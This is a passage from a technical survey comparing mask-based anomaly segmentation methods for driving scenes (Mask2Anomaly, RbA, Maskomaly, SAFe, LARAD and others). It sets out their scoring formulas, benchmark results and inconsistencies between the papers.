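S(c, x) = Σ p(i, c) × m(i, x), where the sum runs over all queries i,

and picks the class with the largest sum.

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) describe the training in *Mask2Anomaly*, a longer version of the same work. For each image, an algorithm pairs every true mask with one predicted mask in the way that minimizes the total mismatch. The loss compares the masks in each pair pixel by pixel and by their overlap, and trains the unpaired queries to output "no object".

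All pixels in a mask share the same class probabilities. If one mask covers an overturned trailer, the trailer's wheel should get about the same anomaly score as the rest, whereas PEBAL and RPL can score the wheel as an ordinary car part. The masks also have fairly sharp edges. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) reports that in the masks the network labels with at least 90% confidence on RoadAnomaly, 93% of the pixel values are at most 0.1, and 80% of the rest are at least 0.9.

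### Three scores from the same masks

Mask2Anomaly, by Rai and colleagues, applies the idea of maximum softmax probability to the sums S. RbA (2023), short for "rejected by all", flags pixels that fit no known class. Maskomaly flags pixels outside every mask with a known label. The RbA formula below is the version in *Prior2Former* (Schmidt, Körner and colleagues, 2025).

- Mask2Anomaly: 1 − max S(c, x), over the known classes c
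- RbA: −Σ sigmoid(S(c, x)), summed over the known classes, with sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))
- Maskomaly, rejection score: the smallest value of 1 − m(i, x) × max p(i, c) over all masks with a known label

Four invented pixels show how the scores differ with 19 classes.

| Pixel | Mask2Anomaly | RbA | Maskomaly, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, fully inside a certain road mask | 0 | −9.73 | 0 |
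| Border, half in a road mask and half in a sidewalk mask | 0.5 | −9.74 | 0.5 |
| Box that no known-class mask covers | 1 | −9.50 | 1 |
| Trailer inside a truck mask with 95% confidence | 0.05 | −9.72 | 0.05 |

RbA treats the border between two known classes like ordinary road because it adds up the support for both classes. Mask2Anomaly raises the anomaly score at the border, for the same reason that softmax scores rise there. Maskomaly corrects this by lowering the score to 0.001 wherever two known-class masks overlap.

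All three scores miss the whole trailer because a mask with a confident known label covers it completely. A pixel detector might still pick out parts of it. Known-class masks often cover small obstacles in the same way. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that over half of the outlier pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found lie inside a known-class mask.

### Mask2Anomaly: attention, pasted objects and a filter

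Applying the Mask2Anomaly formula to an unmodified Mask2Former gives poor results, so Rai and colleagues changed three things.

In Mask2Former, each query uses information only from pixels inside its current mask, so it can miss an unknown object in the background. Global masked attention adds a second term for the pixels outside the mask.

The network then trains for 4,000 more steps on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects, using the same AnomalyMix procedure as PEBAL. The aim of this contrastive training is a low anomaly score A on inlier pixels and a high one on pasted pixels. The printed loss doesn't quite do this. With s for the largest class sum, it is s²/2 on inlier pixels, which would push s towards zero and make ordinary street look anomalous. The loss fits the description if A = 1 − s takes the place of −s in the formula:

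- inlier pixel: A²/2
- pasted pixel: max(0, 0.75 − A)²/2

A pasted pixel then adds nothing once its score reaches 0.75.

The last change is a filter that sets the score to zero in background regions such as sky, buildings and vegetation, but not on the road. Rai and colleagues reason that unknown objects are countable things and often lie on the road. In their formula, a pixel keeps its score only if it lies inside a mask that the network labels as road or as a countable object with over 95% confidence. An unknown object outside all such masks would get a score of zero, although in the text they describe the filter as removing only background masks.

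They tested the changes on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mask2Former | 10.60 | 89.35 |
| Global attention | 32.35 | 25.95 |
| Global attention and filter | 35.05 | 87.11 |
| Contrastive training and filter | 57.23 | 31.93 |
| Global attention and contrastive training | 68.95 | 24.07 |
| All three | 69.41 | 9.46 |

Contrastive training on pasted objects roughly doubles AP and determines whether the filter helps. Without this training, the filter raises FPR95 from 26% to 87%, as would happen if it erased more than 5% of the outlier pixels. With it, the filter lowers FPR95 from 24% to 9%. The filter is therefore useful only if the masks already handle unknown objects correctly.

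The final network has a mean IoU of 78.9% on the Cityscapes validation images, higher than plain Mask2Former's 77.4%. Mask2Former with global attention alone reaches 80.5%, so training on outliers lowers the score by about 1.6 points.

### Maskomaly: no outlier training, but labelled anomalies

Maskomaly uses a trained Mask2Former without changing it. Because unknown objects often lie inside known-class masks, Ackermann and Sakaridis add an acceptance score to the rejection score. They found that some queries tend to produce masks of unknown objects, even though standard training would discard those masks. The acceptance score is the largest value of m(i, x) × p(i, no object) over these queries, and the final score is 0.6 × rejection + 0.4 × acceptance.

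The paper selects these queries using the ten labelled validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, keeping each query whose masks overlap the true anomalies with an average IoU above 25%. It uses the same images to identify queries that respond to the ground. The paper calls the method zero-shot because it isn't trained on anomalies, but choosing queries with labelled anomalies is also a form of supervision.

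These choices account for much of the accuracy. On RoadAnomaly, the rejection score and border rule alone give an AP of 45.5%. Adding the acceptance score raises it to 63.2%, and adding the ground queries raises it to 70.9%. On the hidden anomaly-track images, AP rises from 58.4% with the rejection score and border rule to 93.4% with the complete method.

Ackermann and Sakaridis also measured the widest range of thresholds over which pixel F1 stays above 60%. On RoadAnomaly, this range covers 67% of the scale from 0 to 1 for Maskomaly and 25% for maximised entropy. Maximised entropy still has the higher AP, at 79.7%. A threshold is therefore easier to choose for Maskomaly on these images, which is consistent with its nearly binary masks. As with the S2M averages, stretching the scores would change the width of this range without changing the masks that thresholding can produce.

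### How much the pasted outliers add

Mask2Anomaly uses pasted COCO objects as training outliers, while RbA and EAM each exist with and without outlier training. EAM is a mask-based detector from the group behind DenseHybrid. For each pixel, it multiplies each mask's value by that mask's largest class probability, adds up the products, and flags the pixel if the sum is low. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. The anomaly-track figures come from Ackermann and Sakaridis. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports the other RbA figures.

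| Detector | Test set | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Anomaly track | 86.1 / 15.9 | 94.5 / 4.6 |
| RbA | RoadAnomaly | 78.5 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 |
| RbA | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| EAM | Anomaly track | 76.3 / 93.9 | 93.8 / 4.1 |

RbA works fairly well without training on outliers and gains seven to ten points of AP from it. EAM's FPR95 of 93.9% without such training suggests that known-class masks cover more than 5% of the outlier pixels with high confidence, as in the trailer example. Training on outliers seems to prevent this.

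### Component scores against PEBAL and RPL

The next table compares the detectors on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan images. Each cell gives the result for the anomaly track, then the obstacle track. RbA's component scores come from He and colleagues, and its AP comes from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

| Detector | AP | sIoU | PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 49.1 / 5.0 | 38.9 / 29.9 | 27.2 / 7.6 | 14.5 / 5.5 |
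| RPL with CoroCL | 83.5 / 85.9 | 49.8 / 52.6 | 30.0 / 56.7 | 30.2 / 56.7 |
| Plain Mask2Former | – | 25.2 / 5.0 | 18.2 / 21.9 | 15.3 / 4.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 93.3 | 60.4 / 61.4 | 45.7 / 70.3 | 48.6 / 69.8 |
| RbA | 90.9 / 91.8 | 55.7 / 58.4 | 52.1 / 58.8 | 46.8 / 60.9 |
| EAM | 93.8 / – | 67.1 / – | 53.8 / – | 60.9 / – |
| Maskomaly | 93.4 / – | 55.4 / – | 51.5 / – | 49.9 / – |

Some of these figures differ between papers. Ackermann and Sakaridis give RbA an AP of 94.5% and a component F1 of 51.9% on the anomaly track, probably from a different submission. They also give Mask2Anomaly a slightly lower sIoU and a higher PPV than Rai and colleagues do. These differences are small compared with the lead over RPL.

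Mask-based detectors have a much larger advantage in component F1 than in AP. Mask2Anomaly's AP on the anomaly track is five points above RPL's, but its component F1 is 18 points higher. Both sIoU and PPV improve, so the masks cover real objects better and the predicted regions contain less background.

At pixel level, Mask2Anomaly and RPL are nearly tied. Rai and colleagues report that their method cuts the average false positive rate by 60%, but their comparison does not include RPL, which appeared at the same conference. Over the same five test sets, Mask2Anomaly averages an AP of 80.6% and an FPR95 of 6.7%, while RPL's published results average 78.2% and 6.6%. RPL is better on the small obstacles of the hidden Lost & Found images, with an AP of 54.0% against 46.0%. Both are far ahead of PEBAL, which averages 47.2% and 21.5%. (Rai and colleagues print an average FPR95 of 31.5% for PEBAL,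 but their own figures for the five sets average 21.5%.)

### Masks or a stronger backbone?

Maskomaly uses a large transformer, Swin-L, as its backbone, so its lead over PEBAL and RPL may come partly from better features. This explanation does not apply to Mask2Anomaly, whose ResNet-50 backbone is smaller than the WideResNet38 in PEBAL and RPL.

But a mask-based network does not produce good anomaly masks by itself. Plain Mask2Former has a component F1 of only 4.8% on the obstacle track, about the same as PEBAL, so the gain must come from combining masks with the other changes. The background filter probably doesn't explain the 13-point lead over RPL on that track, because the evaluation there counts only the road, which the filter leaves mostly unchanged. It may explain more of the lead on the anomaly track. Nobody seems to have tried the filter on RPL's scores.

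Rai and colleagues also varied the backbone of plain Mask2Former, without outlier training, on the Lost & Found validation images.

| Network | Backbone | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Mask2Former | ResNet-101 | 9.1 | 45.8 |
| Mask2Former | Swin-T | 24.5 | 38.0 |
| Mask2Former | Swin-S | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| Mask2Former with global attention | ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 26.0 |

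Going from ResNet-50 to Swin-S triples AP, so comparisons between mask-based detectors with different backbones are unreliable. Changing only the attention has about the same effect. The backbone also determines whether Maskomaly has useful masks, since Ackermann and Sakaridis found masks that overlap anomalies with an IoU above 40% only in the larger backbones they tried.

Schmidt and colleagues compared RbA, EAM, Mask2Anomaly and their own Prior2Former with the same ResNet-50, training and method of grouping flagged pixels into objects, and without outlier data. They measured panoptic quality, which combines the number of objects found with how well their masks fit. On LostAndFound, it was 7.3% for RbA, 8.8% for EAM, 9.9% for Mask2Anomaly and 11.2% for Prior2Former. With everything else equal, the choice of score makes only a modest difference to how well these detectors separate objects.

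Scoring whole masks also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar surroundings. Delić and colleagues report results for detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on still images from the ISSU driving benchmark. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95.

| Detector | Obstacle set | Anomaly set |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 73.6 / 40.8 | 48.3 / 64.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 63.3 / 45.8 | 37.5 / 79.8 |
| RbA | 76.1 / 68.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 |
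| SAFe | 93.8 / 1.7 | 32.1 / 16.9 |

PEBAL has a lower FPR95 than Mask2Anomaly and RbA on both sets and on the benchmark's video frames. RbA ranks the easier outlier pixels better than PEBAL does but has more trouble with the hardest ones. This would happen if a known-class mask sometimes covers a whole unknown object, giving all of the object's pixels very low anomaly scores. Delić and colleagues do not test this explanation.

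### OoDIS: from anomalous pixels to separate objects

The detectors above still merge their masks into one score map. OoDIS tests whether they can also separate individual objects. Nekrasov and colleagues evaluated three methods that each form objects differently.

- **U3HS** trains the network to give pixels of the same object similar embeddings, then clusters the embeddings in uncertain regions. It uses neither outlier data nor an additional segmentation model.
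- **Mask2Anomaly** takes connected regions of its score map as objects. It discards some false ones by checking their overlap with known-class masks and the entropy of their class probabilities.
- **UGainS** starts from RbA's score map, spreads points over the high-scoring regions and gives them to SAM as prompts for outlining the objects.

The table gives instance AP, then AP50, in percent.

| Test set | U3HS | Mask2Anomaly | UGainS |
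|---|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found | 0.19 / 0.73 | 11.73 / 23.64 | 27.14 / 45.82 |
| Anomaly track | 0.00 / 0.00 | 4.78 / 9.03 | 11.42 / 19.15 |
| Obstacle track | 0.22 / 0.62 | 17.23 / 28.44 | 27.22 / 46.54 |
| Mean | 0.19 / 0.58 | 13.73 / 24.30 | 25.19 / 42.81 |

The mean weights each test set by its number of images, so the anomaly track, which is the hardest, counts for only 13% of the mean even though it contains 43% of the objects.

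U3HS often detects the unknown objects, but its outlines are too inaccurate to count as correct. Nekrasov and colleagues had to reimplement it with the help of its developers because its code was not public. UGainS and OoDIS share some authors, and OoDIS ran UGainS with its default settings.

A method can score well on pixels and still separate objects poorly. On the anomaly track, Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 88.7%, a component F1 of 48.6% and an instance AP of 4.8%. Part of the drop comes from flocks and herds, since a mask over several animals can match at most one of them. In Nekrasov and colleagues' example images, Mask2Anomaly merges neighbouring objects.

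Merging can't explain the gap between pixel AP (93.3%) and instance AP (17.2%) on the obstacle track, where most scenes contain only one or two objects. Results by object size, averaged over the three test sets, suggest another cause.

| Object size in pixels | UGainS, instance AP | Mask2Anomaly, instance AP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| Over 10,000 | 17.4 | 32.2 |

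Both methods do badly on small objects, which hardly affect pixel AP. Most of UGainS's lead comes from objects under 1,000 pixels. On large objects, Mask2Anomaly is clearly better, even though it doesn't use SAM. One possible reason is that a single point on a cow is ambiguous, so SAM may outline only the head or one leg. Nekrasov and colleagues do not examine this explanation, but they note that UGainS produces too many false masks.

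UGainS predicts an average of 12.4 objects per image and Mask2Anomaly 9.7, while the test images contain an average of 2.2. The evaluation's low confidence thresholds encourage extra predictions, which lower instance AP only when they rank above correct ones.

Mean AP is even lower for bounding boxes than for masks, falling from 25.2% to 11.1% for UGainS and from 13.7% to 1.2% for Mask2Anomaly. Nekrasov and colleagues explain that small errors at the edge of a mask change its box much more than its area. For example, a thin strip of road attached to the mask of a crate may add few pixels but double the width of the bounding box. Such errors matter to a planner that represents obstacles as boxes.

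### Prior2Former: evidence instead of outliers

Schmidt and colleagues object that methods using pasted outliers or models such as SAM rely on knowledge of what unknown objects might look like, and that this knowledge will never cover everything. They train Prior2Former only on the known classes. For each pixel and mask, it predicts two positive numbers, α for the evidence that the pixel belongs to the mask and β for the evidence that it does not. The mask value is α / (α + β).

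To score a pixel, Prior2Former takes the mask with the largest α, ignoring masks labelled "no object". It multiplies that mask's value at the pixel by the mask's largest class probability, and the anomaly score is the negative of this product. Prior2Former then groups the high-scoring pixels into objects by clustering their embeddings.

The total evidence, α + β, should show how certain the network's prediction for a pixel is. During training, three quarters of the pixels in the loss are those with the least total evidence, and the rest are chosen at random. The final score does not use the total directly, so a pixel with α = 20 and β = 10 gets the same mask value as one with α = 2 and β = 1.

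On OoDIS, Prior2Former has a mean instance AP of 3.2% and an AP50 of 8.9%. This is far above U3HS, the other method without outlier data or an external model, but about a quarter of Mask2Anomaly's result. On the anomaly track, its instance AP is only 0.6%. Methods that avoid assumptions about unknown objects are therefore still much less accurate on these test sets, although the test sets may favour methods whose training objects resemble the test objects.

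### SAFe: the best OoDIS results

SAFe has the highest published OoDIS results as of late 2026. It computes anomaly scores with normalising flows, which estimate how likely the features of two frozen DINOv3 networks are under each known class. SAFe then averages the scores within SAM3 segments and suppresses known background.

To form objects, SAFe thresholds the averaged map and finds connected regions. It replaces each region with the best-fitting SAM3 segment if their IoU is at least 0.5, then adds further segments that each cover at least 10% of the remaining area, so it can split a connected herd into individual animals. Each segment's confidence is the mean anomaly score inside it.

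Instance AP is 32.6% on Lost & Found, 17.7% on the anomaly track and 41.7% on the obstacle track. The mean, weighted by images as in the benchmark, is about 35.5%, ten points above UGainS. Most objects on the anomaly track go unmatched even at the lenient threshold, where AP50 is 26.3%.

SAFe's main limit is speed. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels over 100 metres. SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. The ISSU results also show a weakness in ranking. On the anomaly set, SAFe has by far the lowest FPR95 in the table but a lower AP than PEBAL, so some known objects or background must score higher than many real anomalies.

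### Adding language: road gaps and text features

Two methods from 2026 use CLIP, which matches images with text, to reduce errors in mask-based detectors. The query-guided polygon method extends Maskomaly, without any training, by searching for gaps in the road mask. The network's twentieth query always outlines the road. The method fills in this outline and treats any patch inside it that the road mask leaves out as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each patch with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If no description fits with over 80% confidence, the patch gets an anomaly score of 0.99.

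This greatly improves the detection of small obstacles. On the Lost & Found validation images, AP rises from 17.2% for Maskomaly to 67.4%, and to 75.0% when CLIP can also choose descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". FPR95 falls from 35.7% to 11.2%. On RoadAnomaly, AP rises by only two points. The paper reports no component or instance scores, so it is unclear whether the gaps make good object masks.

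The method also depends on query numbers specific to one trained network. After retraining, a different query might outline the road, and someone would have to find which one. An obstacle at the edge of the road may leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole, and filling holes would not recover it.

He and colleagues build VL-Anomaly on Mask2Anomaly. Their added module trains the image features to match CLIP's text features for the known classes, so that an unusual-looking sky should still match "sky". The anomaly score is

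The anomaly score is 1 − max over c of [0.7 × mask confidence + 0.2 × similarity to the learned text + 0.1 × CLIP similarity of the whole image].

The method still trains on pasted COCO objects, and He and colleagues name the hand-set weights as its main limitation.

At object level, VL-Anomaly hardly improves on Mask2Anomaly. Component F1 rises from 48.6% to 48.7% on the anomaly track and from 69.8% to 70.1% on the obstacle track. PPV rises by three or four points, which fits the aim of removing false detections in the background, but sIoU falls slightly. The paper reports its anomaly-track F1 as the best, although its table lists 49.9% for Maskomaly.

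The largest reported pixel gain is probably a mistake. He et al. report that AP on the Lost & Found validation images rises from 46.0% to 69.5%. But 46.0% is Mask2Anomaly's AP on the hidden test images. Rai et al. report 69.4% for it on the validation images, so the two methods would be almost equal there.

### LARAD and the current SegmentMeIfYouCan results

Mu and colleagues argue that detectors trained on pasted COCO objects learn to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane, and its texture is the same in both places. For LARAD, they therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes scenes and placed them on the road, then removed implausible results by hand. They train on the resulting set of over 6,000 images along with conventional synthetic outliers.

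LARAD adds a small trained branch to a frozen mask-based network. An initial score map, computed as in Mask2Anomaly but without Mask2Anomaly's filter, marks suspicious areas. New queries gather information only from those areas and produce the final anomaly masks.

The best recent results on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan images are close together. UNO (2024) is another mask-based detector, and UEM (2025) compares how well features fit models of inliers and outliers. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95, in percent.

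| Detector | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| UEM | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |

LARAD has the highest AP on the anomaly track, and SAFe has the highest on the obstacle track. LARAD is weaker on Lost & Found, with an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 11.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute this weakness to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

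The best detectors on these two tracks have AP above 95%, so the pixel metrics barely distinguish them. Component F1 would still show differences, but neither the SAFe nor the LARAD paper reports it. The highest component F1 values in the papers above are older: 60.9% for EAM on the anomaly track and 86.5% for RPL with OoDDINO on the obstacle track.
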